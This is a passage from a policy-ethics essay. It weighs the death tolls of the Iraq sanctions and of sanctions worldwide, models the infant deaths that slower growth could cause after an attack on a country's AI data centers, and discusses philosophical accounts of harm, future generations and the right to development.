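
After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials obtained the report of a 1997 census by Saddam Hussein's government. The UN inquiry's working group preferred this census and one from 1987 to the UNICEF survey, and concluded that there had been up to 68,000 additional child deaths between 1991 and 1995. The group also suggested that the Iraqi government might have tampered with UNICEF's data.

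The working group's estimate had weaknesses too. The census asked women only how many children they had borne and how many were still alive. Without dates, a sudden rise in deaths is easy to miss. In 1997, 3.5 percent of the women who had ever married did not answer the question about surviving children, compared with 1.5 percent ten years earlier. The group assumed that most of them had lost no children, which made its estimated death rate much lower. It also believed that child mortality before the war was about 85 per 1,000, far higher than UNICEF's figure, so it found a smaller increase.

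Dyson rejected the group's conclusions in 2006. He called the suggestion of tampering far-fetched, because faking a birth-history survey well enough to fool an expert panel would take considerable skill. He also had to explain why mothers reported far fewer deaths in the 2004 Iraq Living Conditions Survey than in 1999. He thought the mothers interviewed in 2004 were hiding deaths. Each household member received a food ration, so a family that kept a dead child's name on its ration card would get more to eat. A mother who had done this would be reluctant to tell an official interviewer that the child was dead.

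This is a plausible reason to lie, but Dyson had to assume a great deal of lying. To correct for it, he more than tripled the death rates that the 2004 survey gave for the years after 1990. He took the size of the correction from the UNICEF survey, so the corrected figures were bound to resemble UNICEF's. Mothers also had the same reason to hide deaths in 1999, when families depended heavily on their rations, yet interviewers that year recorded a great many deaths.

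Dyson changed his mind after another national survey in 2006. In *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (2009), he wrote that neither of the newer surveys showed a sharp increase in the early 1990s and that the Iraqi government had probably manipulated the 1999 data. A third survey, in 2011, gave a similar result. In *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (2017), Dyson and Cetorelli called the 1999 survey an "especially masterful fraud".

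| Survey | Size | Who provided or helped to organize the interviewers | Child deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Study Team, 1991 | 9,034 households | Independent researchers | 128 (January to August 1991) |
| Baghdad, 1995 | 64 clusters of households | Saddam Hussein's government | 198 (1990–95) |
| Baghdad follow-up, 1996 | Included 20 of the same clusters | Iraqi government, with foreign supervisors and interviewers | 38 |
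| UNICEF, center and south, 1999 | 24,000 households | Saddam Hussein's government | 131 (1994–99) |
| UNICEF, north, 1999 | 16,000 households | Kurdish authorities | 72 (1994–99) |
| Iraq Living Conditions Survey, 2004 | 21,000 households | Iraqi statistical office and a Norwegian institute | About 40 (1995–2000) |
| Multiple Indicator Cluster Survey, 2006 | 18,000 households | Iraqi Ministry of Health and UNICEF | About 40 (1995–2000) |
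| Multiple Indicator Cluster Survey, 2011 | 36,000 households | Iraqi Ministry of Health and UNICEF | About 40 (1995–2000) |

Apart from the survey of the war months in 1991, the very high rates appear only where Saddam Hussein's government supplied the interviewers without close foreign supervision. A regional comparison by Spagat supports this pattern. In the north, where Baghdad could not interfere, the Iraq Family Health Survey, also conducted after the invasion, put child mortality in the mid-1990s at 78 per 1,000, close to UNICEF's 68. In the center and south, where Baghdad could interfere, the survey's estimate was 56, less than half of UNICEF's 130.

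The later surveys probably missed some deaths. Their rates for the 1980s are also lower than UNICEF's, and Dyson and Cetorelli acknowledge that older women tend to leave out children who died long ago. But such omissions would not make the gap between the surveys and UNICEF's figures widen suddenly in 1991, so there is a strong case that the 1999 figures were far too high. How the fraud happened is less certain. Dyson and Cetorelli suggest that officials could have pressured the interviewers or altered the data during entry, and they noted in 2017 that UNICEF had not made the data public.

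By then the UN had revised its own estimates. The Iraq Inquiry's *Civilian casualties*, part of the official British investigation of the war, gives figures of 55 per 1,000 in 1989, 46 in 1999, 42 in 2003 and 37 in 2010, a slow decline with no sudden rise.

Opponents of the sanctions had used UNICEF's child mortality figures to argue for lifting them, and Tony Blair later used the figures to defend the invasion of Iraq. In February 2003 the British Foreign Office told the prime minister's staff that no truly reliable figures existed, but an official passed UNICEF's numbers to Blair without that warning. In 2010 Blair told the Iraq Inquiry that child mortality had fallen from 130 to 40 per 1,000 and credited the removal of Saddam Hussein.

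### Deaths from a lack of progress

Children may have died because of the sanctions even if the death rate never rose. Emersberger, a critic of the sanctions, compares Iraq with Saudi Arabia in an exchange with Spagat. Child mortality in Saudi Arabia fell from 44 per 1,000 in 1991 to 26 in 1998 and 20 in 2009, while Iraq's hardly fell. He calculates that over 100,000 fewer young children would have died between 1990 and 2002 if Iraq had kept pace. He attributes those deaths to the 1991 war and the sanctions together.

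Spagat replies that Iraq had fallen behind before the embargo. According to UNICEF, its rate in 1980 was 69 per 1,000, compared with Saudi Arabia's 89. By 1990 Iraq's rate had fallen to 46 and Saudi Arabia's to 43. The war with Iran and Saddam Hussein's misrule are obvious possible causes of Iraq's slower progress. Spagat accepts that sanctions were probably one reason progress was slow afterward, but considers it hazardous to attribute a specific number of deaths to them.

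Emersberger answers that the calculation can be done without Saudi Arabia. Iraq's own rate had fallen by a third during the 1980s, despite the war with Iran. If it had fallen by another third in each of the next two decades, it would have reached about 20 by 2010, and the toll for 1990 to 2002 would again come to about 100,000.

This is a reasonable argument, because a policy that keeps child mortality from falling harms children even if conditions get no worse. But the figure of 100,000 depends entirely on the assumed trend, since child mortality did not rise in the data. It also includes the effects of the bombing and of the government's own decisions. Dyson and Cetorelli point out that child mortality did not fall much faster after the sanctions ended in 2003, and that by 2010 to 2015 it was still about twice as high as in most neighboring countries. The violence after the invasion may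 explain some of this, but the pattern still suggests that the embargo was not the only thing slowing Iraq's progress.

The sanctions probably caused well under half a million child deaths, and the number may be in the tens of thousands. Nobody can rule out a figure near 100,000, especially if it includes deaths that further progress in child survival would have prevented.

### Which objections depend on the number

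A lower toll weakens the charge that the embargo was disproportionate. If the embargo killed half a million children, its defenders would need to show that it prevented something on the scale of a major war. If it killed a tenth as many, they could argue more plausibly that keeping Iraq from rearming justified the deaths, although the toll would still be terrible. Stahl's comparison with Hiroshima depends on the high figure. Iraq would also be a much weaker example for Gordon's argument that sanctions do more harm than good if the toll were lower.

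Her Kantian objection does not depend on how many civilians died, because it applies even if the Iraqis whose hardship was meant to pressure their government only went hungry.

Christiansen and Powers's condition is that sanctions must not endanger survival or severely damage health, and checking it doesn't require a death count either. In 1996, more than 30 percent of young children in the center and south had stunted growth. National income per person had fallen from $3,510 in 1989 to $450 in 1996, according to figures Ali and Shah cite. Even someone who accepts Dyson and Cetorelli's conclusions could think the embargo failed this test before the food deliveries began. Part of the blame would fall on the bombing, and part on Baghdad, which could have had a relief program in 1991.

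Albright's answer raises a separate moral problem, because people are responsible for what they are willing to do as well as for what happens. An official who continues a policy while believing it has killed half a million children is willing to accept those deaths, even if the belief is false. Defenders of economic pressure often say that a government can ease it when it harms people too much, but Albright believed the harm was enormous and still thought the policy was justified. Concern about the suffering did lead the Security Council to ease the pressure, though this took years. The Council approved Oil-for-Food, raised the limit on oil sales in 1998 and removed it in 1999.

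Saddam Hussein's government displayed children's deaths to pressure the countries imposing sanctions to give in, whereas in a siege civilian deaths are supposed to pressure the rulers. After the invasion, an Iraqi doctor told a journalist that the authorities had kept children's bodies in a morgue until there were enough for a mass funeral, at which they blamed the sanctions. The doctor also said that officials had told staff to hold back donated vaccines until they reached or passed their expiry date, and then to tell television crews that the UN was making Iraqis suffer. A foreign state that damages a country's economy can't rely on a government like this to protect its people, because the government gains from their suffering, or at least from the appearance of it.

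If one country disabled another's data centers, the victim would have a similar reason to exaggerate the deaths, and the attacker would have reason to play them down. Outsiders could not determine how many people had died without access to hospitals and households, which the victim's government might refuse. In Iraq, researchers completed reliable surveys only after the government had fallen, but judging whether an action is proportionate requires an estimate before anyone acts.

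## What people lose when an economy or its computing is damaged

Iraq is a poor guide to what economic pressure usually does, because of the war, the uprisings and Saddam Hussein's government. A government trying to estimate deaths before it acts would learn more by comparing many countries. Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025) did this for 152 countries from 1971 to 2021 in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*. They estimated that unilateral sanctions, those imposed by the United States or the European Union without the United Nations, killed about 564,000 people a year in the last decade of that period.

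### Separating sanctions from the troubles that bring them

Governments tend to impose sanctions on countries already in trouble. A civil war or a brutal ruler can both raise the death rate and bring on sanctions, so a simple comparison would overstate the deaths sanctions cause. Rodríguez and colleagues first compared each country with itself, in years with and without sanctions, after allowing for worldwide changes such as better medical technology. They also accounted for income, girls' schooling, democracy, war and the makeup of the population. Then they used a technique called entropy balancing, which gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones, though it can correct only for measured differences.

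A comparison that holds income constant will also leave out any deaths that sanctions cause by making people poorer.

The timing of the deaths also counts against the idea that rising death rates lead to sanctions. In the three years before sanctions began, death rates in the target countries did not differ significantly from expected levels. Infant mortality was about 6 percent higher than expected in the first three years of economic sanctions, 9 percent higher in the next three and more than 10 percent higher after that. A related test found that future sanctions did not predict present deaths. These checks would not detect a coup or a banking crisis that began in the same year as the sanctions and that could itself have raised death rates.

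The remaining test relies on votes in the UN General Assembly. The United States and Europe seldom impose unilateral sanctions on countries that vote as they do, and a country's votes should not directly affect infant mortality. If deaths rise where voting patterns make sanctions more likely, sanctions are a plausible cause. The estimated increase in infant mortality from sanctions of any kind is about 40 percent with this method, compared with 8 percent in the main analysis. This large gap is a reason for caution. Governments that quarrel with the West may also run their countries badly, although Rodríguez and colleagues report that most of their results hold when they account for trade and economic policy. The method showed no significant effect on deaths among older children or working-age adults.

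The main analysis gave these increases in death rates:

| Age group | Any sanctions | Unilateral sanctions | UN sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns (first four weeks) | 5.5% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| Under 1 | 8.4% | 6.6% | 1.9% |
| Under 5 | 8.8% | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 to 9 | 7.9% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| 10 to 14 | 5.3% | 3.1% | 7.4% |
| 15 to 60 | 3.8% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 60 to 80 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

All the increases for sanctions in general are statistically significant. The increases for unilateral sanctions are also significant, except at ages 10 to 14, but none of the increases for UN sanctions are significant. When Rodríguez and colleagues separated American from European sanctions, the American ones accounted for most of the effect.

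### How a few percent becomes half a million

The estimate of 564,000 deaths a year has an uncertainty range of about 368,000 to 761,000. It amounts to 3.6 percent of all deaths in the sanctioned countries, which implies a total of nearly 16 million a year. For comparison, Rodríguez and colleagues put battle deaths over the same period at 106,000 a year, and cite some estimates of about half a million a year that include civilians killed by war.

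The main analysis records only whether a country was under sanctions, so its average covers everything from a ban on some bank loans to a near-total embargo. If sanctions on a large country were mild, applying the average effect to its population would count many deaths that never happened. Rodríguez and colleagues tested measures of how comprehensive the sanctions were, but the headline figure is not based on them. Many of the death rates are also estimates for countries with poor records, and the surveys in Iraq show how wrong such estimates can be.

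Even if the total is too high, the ages of the dead support Gordon's claim that economic pressure falls hardest on the people least responsible. Children under five account for 51 percent of the deaths that the study attributes to sanctions of all kinds since 1970. People under 15 and those between 60 and 80 together account for 77 percent. Few of them would have had jobs, and even fewer would have had a part in the policy that provoked the sanctions.

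### UN sanctions and life expectancy

An earlier comparison, *Sanctioned to Death?* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2021), reached the opposite result about United Nations sanctions. In 98 poorer and newly industrialized countries from 1977 to 2012, an average episode of UN sanctions shortened life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years, and an episode of American sanctions by 0.4 to 0.5 years. The loss was larger for women than for men, and smaller in countries with better political conditions.

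Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh, Farzanegan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond national resilience*, a letter responding to the newer study, pointed out this conflict and asked for a direct comparison of the evidence. Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann (2023), in *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, had already noticed a similar disagreement. They reviewed one study of child mortality in which American sanctions did more damage than multilateral ones, but thought that study had adjusted less well for how the countries differed before the sanctions.

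UN sanctions may have become gentler, since most recent ones were designed with civilians in mind. Rodríguez and colleagues also suggest that UN decisions receive more public scrutiny. But they warn against concluding that UN sanctions are harmless. Their result for children under five is compatible with anything from a 10 percent fall in mortality to a 12 percent rise, so UN sanctions could have done as much harm as unilateral ones without the study detecting it.

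Gutmann and colleagues also checked what happened when a government only threatened sanctions. Life expectancy did not fall as it did when sanctions were imposed. They offered this as evidence that the troubles that provoke sanctions were not causing the deaths, but it also suggests that an economic threat, like a nuclear one, kills few people if nobody carries it out.

Susan Allen and David Lektzian, whose work Gutmann and colleagues discuss, found that sanctions did not significantly change life expectancy. Allen and Lektzian used military conflict to predict which countries would face sanctions. Gutmann and colleagues object that war shortens lives whether or not sanctions follow, so this method can't isolate the effect of sanctions.

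### Iran, Venezuela and Cuba

Averages can hide countries that fared much better or worse. *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm* (Majdzadeh, 2026) reports that Iran has lived under severe sanctions for decades, yet its life expectancy shows no clear break when they tightened. Majdzadeh, a health researcher at the University of Essex who also signed the 2025 letter, cites a study of 28 Iranian health indicators over 20 years. The study found no stable effect on many major causes of death, but it did find recurring problems with the price and supply of medicine. *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health*, a literature review, cites Iranian studies in which people with multiple sclerosis faced higher and sometimes ruinous bills.

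Majdzadeh thinks Iran's health system and families may have absorbed the harm from sanctions before it reached the death statistics. That is plausible, but the statistics would look the same if sanctions had killed few people. Either way, people can suffer a good deal from sanctions without a visible change in how long they live.

As with Iraq, the argument over Venezuela is about what would have happened without sanctions. The United States restricted the government's borrowing in 2017 and its oil sales in 2019. By 2017 the economy had already shrunk by more than a third, and some economists conclude that the sanctions added little to the collapse. Rodríguez disputes their facts and reasoning. His working paper *The Role of Sanctions in Venezuela's Collapse* argues that they ignore the effect of oil prices. His second reply, *On the implausibility of the benign sanctions hypothesis* (2026),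 calculates that their projections without sanctions imply the economy shrinking by 98 percent and income per person falling to $107 a year. This is a good objection to those projections, but it does not establish how much of the actual decline was due to sanctions.

Cuba used to have a rich country's infant death rate despite being fairly poor. *Impact of economic sanctions on child health in Cuba* (Escobedo, de Armas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate has risen from 4.0 to 9.9 per 1,000 births. A country can evidently lose such an achievement quickly. But the American embargo dates from 1962, and Cuba reached its low rate under it, so the embargo's existence alone can't explain the recent rise.

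### Which channels would operate in a rich country

No country has lost most of its AI facilities to an attack, so nobody can measure how many people would die, but the ways sanctions kill give some indication. When sanctions reduce tax revenue, the government has less to spend on clinics and clean water. Lower exports also leave the country with fewer dollars and euros to import food and medicine. Banks and shipping companies may refuse to handle even permitted sales of drugs, and aid organizations may be unable to work. Gutmann and colleagues add that sewage systems decay and workers accept more dangerous jobs. For UN sanctions, they found some evidence that deaths from cholera rose and public spending on health fell.

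If the United States or China lost many of its AI data centers in an attack but kept its trade, hospitals could still order medicine from abroad, and foreign banks would still handle the payments. The country would earn less foreign currency if it had been selling AI services abroad, and replacing the lost chips might be expensive. But a large exporter of other goods could probably still afford insulin. Most of the ways sanctions cut off imports would not apply unless the attack led to an embargo or a wider war.

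Public revenue would fall because the damaged companies and their former employees would pay less tax. Rich governments can usually borrow to get through a bad year, but a lasting loss of growth would eventually force them to raise taxes or cut spending. *Expanding budget space to improve health outcomes in low- and middle-income countries* finds that tax breaks, which also cost a government revenue, are associated with higher child mortality in the poorer of those countries. The estimated effect in the richer ones was smaller and much less certain, and could be zero or as large as in the poorer ones.

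In very poor countries, even a narrow measure such as suspending aid can affect clinics. Think Global Health describes a study of 88 suspensions of aid to 67 low- and middle-income countries, with an average cut of $213 million in development assistance. According to Rodríguez and colleagues, the study found a significant increase in deaths of mothers and infants. A state capable of building superintelligence would not depend on aid, so it would avoid this particular harm.

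Families would also lose income. In *The wealth of nations and the health of populations*, Daoud (2020) used about three million birth records from 57 low- and middle-income countries and found that crises in which governments can't pay their debts raised child mortality after the first month of life. The size of the effect depended most on whether a child was born in a low-income country. Gutmann and colleagues cite research showing that economic shocks in developing countries raise infant mortality twice as much for girls as for boys, apparently because families protect their sons first.

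The evidence from rich countries is different. Christopher Ruhm's "Are Recessions Good for Your Health?" (2000) found that death rates in American states fell slightly when unemployment rose. One reason is that people drive less in a recession, so fewer die on the roads. But "Job Displacement and Mortality" (2009), by Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter, found that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania rose by at least half in the year after they lost their jobs in a mass layoff. An attack on AI facilities could therefore kill some of the people it put out of work, even if the country's overall death rate did not rise.

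An economy's size matters as well as its wealth. Florian Neumeier, one of Gutmann's coauthors, cautioned in a press release from the research network CESifo (2023) that past sanctions mostly hit smaller economies, so they can't be used to predict the effects on one as large as Russia's. The Chinese and American economies are much larger than Russia's.

### Ten years of slower growth

A simple calculation gives a sense of how many lives might depend on growth. Imagine a country whose income per person would have grown by 4 percent a year. After an attack on its AI industry, income grows by only 2 percent a year for ten years. At the end of the decade people are 22 percent richer than they were at the start, but 17.6 percent poorer than they would have been:

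(1.02 ÷ 1.04)¹⁰ = 0.824

That is a severe loss, between two earlier estimates that *Sanctioned to Death?* cites. Neuenkirch and Neumeier attributed a 13 percent reduction in national income to American sanctions and a 25 percent reduction to UN sanctions.

The income elasticity of infant mortality is the percentage by which infant mortality changes when income rises by 1 percent. Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers, in "Wealthier Is Healthier" (1996), estimated that it lies between −0.2 and −0.4 in developing countries over the long run. They calculated that poor economic performance in the 1980s was responsible for more than half a million child deaths in the developing world in 1990 alone. With an elasticity of −0.3, the middle of their range, infant mortality in the imaginary country ends about 6 percent higher than it would have been:

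0.824⁻⁰·³ = 1.06

Suppose that 8 million babies are born there each year, roughly as many as in China today, and that even with faster growth 5 in every 1,000 would have died before their first birthday. That is 40,000 deaths a year, and 6 percent of that is about 2,400. The total over the decade would be about 13,000 if mortality responded to income at once and the rate with faster growth stayed at 5 per 1,000 throughout.

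The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column gives the extra infant deaths in the tenth year, except where the period is different.

| Assumption changed | Increase in infant mortality | Extra deaths in the final year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 2,400 |
| Elasticity of −0.1 | 2.0% | 800 |
| Elasticity of −0.2 | 4.0% | 1,600 |
| Elasticity of −0.4 | 8.1% | 3,200 |
| Growth of 3% instead of 4% | 2.9% | 1,200 |
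| No growth at all instead of 4% | 12.5% | 5,000 |
| Slower growth lasts 5 years | 3.0% | 1,200 |
| Slower growth lasts 20 years | 12.4% | 4,900 |
| 4 million births a year | 6.0% | 1,200 |
| Infant mortality of 25 per 1,000 | 6.0% | 12,000 |

The elasticity is the weakest assumption because it comes from poorer countries. Where few infants die, many of the remaining deaths result from very premature births or genetic disorders, which extra income may do little to prevent. Even among poorer countries, the link between hardship and infant deaths can depend on a few extreme cases. *Socioeconomic, institutional, environmental, and demographic determinants of population health* finds that infant mortality rises with a measure of economic misery across 90 developing countries, but the link is no longer statistically significant after reducing the influence of the most extreme observations. An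 elasticity near zero is plausible for a rich country, and it would bring the estimated number of deaths near zero too.

The estimate could also be too low. It leaves out everyone over the age of one, and income may be a poor measure of what people lose if the AI systems would have found new drugs or improved medical care. In that case, people in other countries would lose those benefits too.

In this example, with an elasticity of −0.3, infant mortality falls either way, from 5.6 per 1,000 to 5.0 with growth of 4 percent but only to 5.3 with growth of 2 percent. The extra deaths are therefore like the ones Emersberger counted in Iraq, which further progress would have prevented. Whether a country is harmed by losing growth it never had is a separate question, but if the elasticity is right, more infants will die when growth is slower.

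Even the highest figures in the table are thousands of times smaller than the tens of millions of deaths McNamara thought necessary to deter Moscow. This supports the view that a threat to growth is much less grave than a nuclear threat, but not the stronger claim that threatening growth endangers only money.

### When data centers fail

Slower growth takes years to cause deaths, but people notice within minutes when a data center shuts down. Iranian drone strikes in March 2026 damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf, including two in the United Arab Emirates that were hit directly, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

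The services that failed had little to do with AI. Besides the banking and food-delivery apps, *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* lists payments, ride sharing and business software. The American military also used Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but did not disclose whether the strikes affected it. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes*, millions of people in the Emirates woke up unable to pay for a taxi or check their bank balance. Foreigners make up nearly 89 percent of the population there, and many depend on these apps to manage their money. Someone with cash at home could wait for the bank to recover, but a migrant worker with no savings might have trouble buying food, like the poor family in Gordon's example.

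Accidents can do similar damage. On October 20, 2025, a software fault at Amazon's data centers in northern Virginia disrupted the payment app Venmo, several British banks and the website of Britain's tax authority for hours. A month earlier, a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, forced officials to shut down 647 public systems, including online banking at the post office. The fire also destroyed a storage system where civil servants kept their work, which had no outside backup.

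Engineers usually prepare for accidents by spreading important systems over several buildings, so one can take over when another fails. A deliberate attack can defeat this precaution by hitting several buildings at once, as Iran did in the Emirates.

Most of these losses were inconveniences, but computer failures in hospitals have killed people even in rich countries. In June 2024 criminals disabled the systems of Synnovis, a company that ran blood tests for several London hospitals. A year later King's College Hospital confirmed that one of its patients had died during the disruption, and that a long wait for a test result had contributed. "Hacked to Pieces?" (2023), by Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay, estimates that similar attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, from 2016 to 2021.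 The criminals wanted money and, like a state that sabotages a data center, could achieve their aim without anyone dying.

Patients and bank customers don't depend on a data center that only trains an unfinished model. Damaging it becomes more dangerous once the model is finished and other organizations start to rely on it. If a hospital loses the AI system that reads its scans, it can go back to using its radiologists if it still employs them. If it has let them go, patients will wait, and some may have cancers that need prompt treatment.

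Before attacking a data center, a state could estimate how many people would die from the outage only if it knew which hospitals, banks and emergency services relied on the building and what they could use instead. Cloud companies rarely publish this information, and a hospital may not know which data center holds its own records.

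## Whether a future that never arrives can be a harm

In the earlier example of an attack that halves a country's growth, people end the decade 22 percent richer than they began it but 17.6 percent poorer than they would have been. The attacker and the target's government could agree on both figures but disagree about what counts as harm. The attacker could argue that the attack harmed nobody because people still became richer, while the government could argue that it harmed everybody because they would otherwise have been richer.

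### Three accounts of harm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* sets out three accounts of what an action must do to count as harming someone. On the diachronic account, the action must leave a person worse off than they were before. On the counterfactual account, it must leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On the threshold account, it must leave them below some minimum level of well-being, for instance without the means to meet their basic needs. The table applies each account to three kinds of damage.

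| Account | A delayed training run | Ten years of slower growth | An outage that shuts down a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than before | Harms the owners, who lose money, but not the public | Harms only people whose lives get worse, such as those who lose their jobs | Harms patients |
| Worse than otherwise | Harms anyone whom the model would have made better off | Harms nearly everyone | Harms patients |
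| Below a threshold | Harms almost nobody | Harms people who fall into serious need, or stay in it because growth slowed | Harms patients |

The diachronic account suits an attacker best, but it is hard to believe. Suppose a surgeon is about to restore a blind woman's sight, and someone steals the surgeon's instruments. The woman is no worse off than she was the day before, but the thief has obviously harmed her.

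The threshold account also misses clear cases of harm. In the encyclopedia's example, a thief steals a wealthy person's convertible. The owner stays far above any plausible minimum, so the account implies that the theft did no harm. It also implies that making a comfortable American family a tenth poorer would not harm them. The encyclopedia therefore favors a combined account, on which an action can harm people either by making them worse off than they would have been or by leaving them below the threshold. Slower growth then counts as a harm even to people who are still getting richer. The threshold can still help show how serious the harm is.

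The phrase "would otherwise have been" doesn't specify which alternative to compare with. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, compares what happened with what would have happened without the event in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with what would have happened if the agent had not dealt with the person at all. Sabotage is a harm under both comparisons, but a chip embargo may be a harm only under the first. A rival that loses its supplier is worse off than if the sales had continued, but perhaps no worse off than if the supplier had never sold it anything.

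The philosopher Alastair Norcross doubts that any one comparison is correct. In his view, an act is only better or worse than particular alternatives, so sabotaging a data center might be harmful compared with leaving it alone and beneficial compared with bombing it. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the standard view against him. Advocates of MAIM tend to compare sabotage with war or domination by a rival, while the target's citizens are more likely to compare it with no interference at all.

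Counterfactual accounts also have difficulty with cases in which several states want to stop the same project. If the United States destroyed a data center that Russia would have destroyed the next day, the owners would hardly be worse off than if the United States had done nothing, but it would still have wrecked their property. Hanna handles such cases by distinguishing overall harm from pro tanto harm, which is harm in some respect.

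### Harming and failing to benefit

If harm means leaving people worse off than they would have been, withholding a gift may seem to harm the person who would have received it. The philosopher Ben Bradley objects to this definition with an example in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, but Bradley finds it implausible that Batman has harmed him.

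Hanna thinks that both Batman and the Joker have harmed Robin, though only a little. He supports this with a more serious case, in which a thief steals medicine on its way to a patient who will die without it. The thief has taken nothing that the patient had, but has clearly harmed her by preventing a benefit. *Harming by Failing to Benefit* (2017) similarly classes the disputed cases as "preventive harm".

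Justin Klocksiem instead distinguishes harming from failing to benefit by which outcome needed an intervention. Stepping in to stop people from becoming better off when they were already on course to do so harms them, while not stepping in when they would need help to become better off only fails to benefit them. *Harming as making worse off* draws a related line between making someone have a certain level of well-being and merely allowing it. Sabotage is a harm on either test, because the project was going ahead until the saboteur stopped it. Declining to sell chips to a new customer is usually a failure to benefit.

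People have an especially strong claim to have been harmed when someone stops them from getting a benefit they were about to secure by their own effort. Suppose a rival burns the only copy of a student's thesis the night before it is due. She didn't have the degree yet, but she had done the work and needed nothing from the rival except not to interfere. Engineers who have nearly finished a model are in her position. Most of their fellow citizens are more like the patient, because they were counting on other people's work, but the thief harmed the patient too.

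Klocksiem's test also depends on how close the benefit was. A model a week from completion resembles the medicine in the courier's bag. Growth ten years later is more remote, because the model must work and businesses must find profitable uses for it, which Stokes thinks could be difficult. A saboteur who stops a project early takes away a chance of growth, and the harm is smaller if that chance was small.

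Even if sabotage is a harm, it may not be wrong. Hanna warns against calling acts harmful only when we disapprove of them, since someone who kills an attacker in justified self-defense has still harmed the attacker. He also separates the size of a harm from its moral weight. If Batman had meant to give Robin a large sum of money, changing his mind would be a much bigger harm, but he would not necessarily have a strong duty to hand the money over. The Joker has less excuse, because the money was never his to give or keep. Likewise, a country that sabotages a data center has less excuse than one that stops selling chips, which, like Batman, is withholding something of its own.

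### People who are not yet born

A few decades after an attack, most of the people living with its effects would have been born after it, and it is much harder to say how the attack could have harmed them. A person comes from one particular egg and sperm, and even a slight change in the timing of conception would almost certainly have produced somebody else. Kavka called this the precariousness of existence. Public policy has a large effect on who is born. The European Commission has estimated that its Erasmus student exchange program may have led to the birth of more than a million babies, most of whom would probably not have existed otherwise.

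The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains a famous puzzle that Derek Parfit based on this fact. A community decides to use up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse. If it had conserved them, people would have met different partners and had children at different times, so the people who suffer from the shortages would never have been born. If their lives are still worth living, the decision has not made them worse off than they would have been, yet it still seems wrong.

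An attack on a country's AI industry would also change who was born, because people would take different jobs, move to different cities and marry different people. Someone born there thirty years later could not truthfully say that they would have been richer without the attack, because somebody else would have been born instead and been richer.

Philosophers have tried to explain how the people in Parfit's puzzle could have a complaint. Melinda Roberts argues that using up the resources does harm them, but *Roberts on Depletion* (2016) replies that the harm she identifies is many orders of magnitude too small to explain what is wrong. The threshold account avoids the problem because it does not depend on how a person would otherwise have fared. However, Unruh (2024) notes that the philosopher Axel Gosseries rejects this solution. It would also be of little use in the case of a rich country,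 whose later generations would probably be comfortable even after decades of slow growth. The clearest exception is the infants who, in the earlier calculation, die because a country is poorer. Most of them would be conceived after the attack, but a child who dies within a year has presumably fallen below any threshold.

Parfit concluded that it does not matter whether the same people exist in both outcomes. He imagined two medical programs that would prevent a disability in equal numbers of children. One treats fetuses during pregnancy. The other identifies women at risk before they conceive and advises them to wait at least two months while they are treated, so they have different, healthy children. Only the first program makes particular children better off, but Parfit thought both equally worthwhile. If he was right, it is bad if a country's people in 2060 are poorer than the different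 people who would otherwise have lived there. That is a reason to regret the outcome, but it does not give any of those people a personal complaint against the attacker.

The same problem affects the argument that sabotage protects future generations from domination, because sabotage would also change who is born. The threshold account supports the saboteur's case more than the target's, since life under a lasting tyranny might well fall below any reasonable minimum. But both sides generally have stronger arguments when they appeal to the interests of people already alive.

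### Technological standing and the right to development

A country that loses an AI project may also lose its place among the leading technological powers. Unlike growth, which every country can have at once, rank is relative, so when one country loses rank, another gains it. Changes in rank therefore cannot by themselves make an attack worse for the world as a whole.

No company or country has an obvious claim to a particular economic rank. A company that loses its customers to a better competitor is worse off than it would have been, but it has no right to get them back. It does have a complaint if the competitor burns down its factory. Similarly, a country may have no right to lead in AI, but it may have a right to compete without a rival wrecking its data centers.

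A state's standing can also protect things its people do have a claim to, such as their independence. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If the comparison is accurate, a state that disables its rival's project while continuing its own exposes the rival's people to the same danger it says it fears.

China's government says that technology denial, or withholding advanced technology from a country, violates a right to development. By Beijing's account, Xi Jinping told President Biden in April 2024 that China would not sit back and watch if the United States insisted on containing China's high-tech development and depriving it of that right. Chinese diplomats make the same general claim at the United Nations. In September 2026, Sun Lei, then in charge of China's mission there, said that all countries have an equal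 right to pursue development and called for opposition to unilateral sanctions (Zhang, 2026, *UN calls for renewed efforts to realize right to development*). Sun also wants states to negotiate a convention on the right to development.

The right to development comes from the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986), which describes it as an inalienable right of every person and all peoples. The declaration also gives states a duty to cooperate in "eliminating obstacles to development". Sabotaging another country's data centers is hard to reconcile with that duty, and a long embargo on chips may be too. The declaration also says national policies should aim at "constant improvement" in people's well-being, so by its standard it isn't enough that people are no worse off than before.

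The General Assembly adopted the declaration by 146 votes to one, with the United States voting against and eight states abstaining. Subedi, in *Declaration on the Right to Development*, explains that it is not legally binding and that states and scholars dispute its content. He thinks it can be read as giving rights to states, although individuals are its main beneficiaries.

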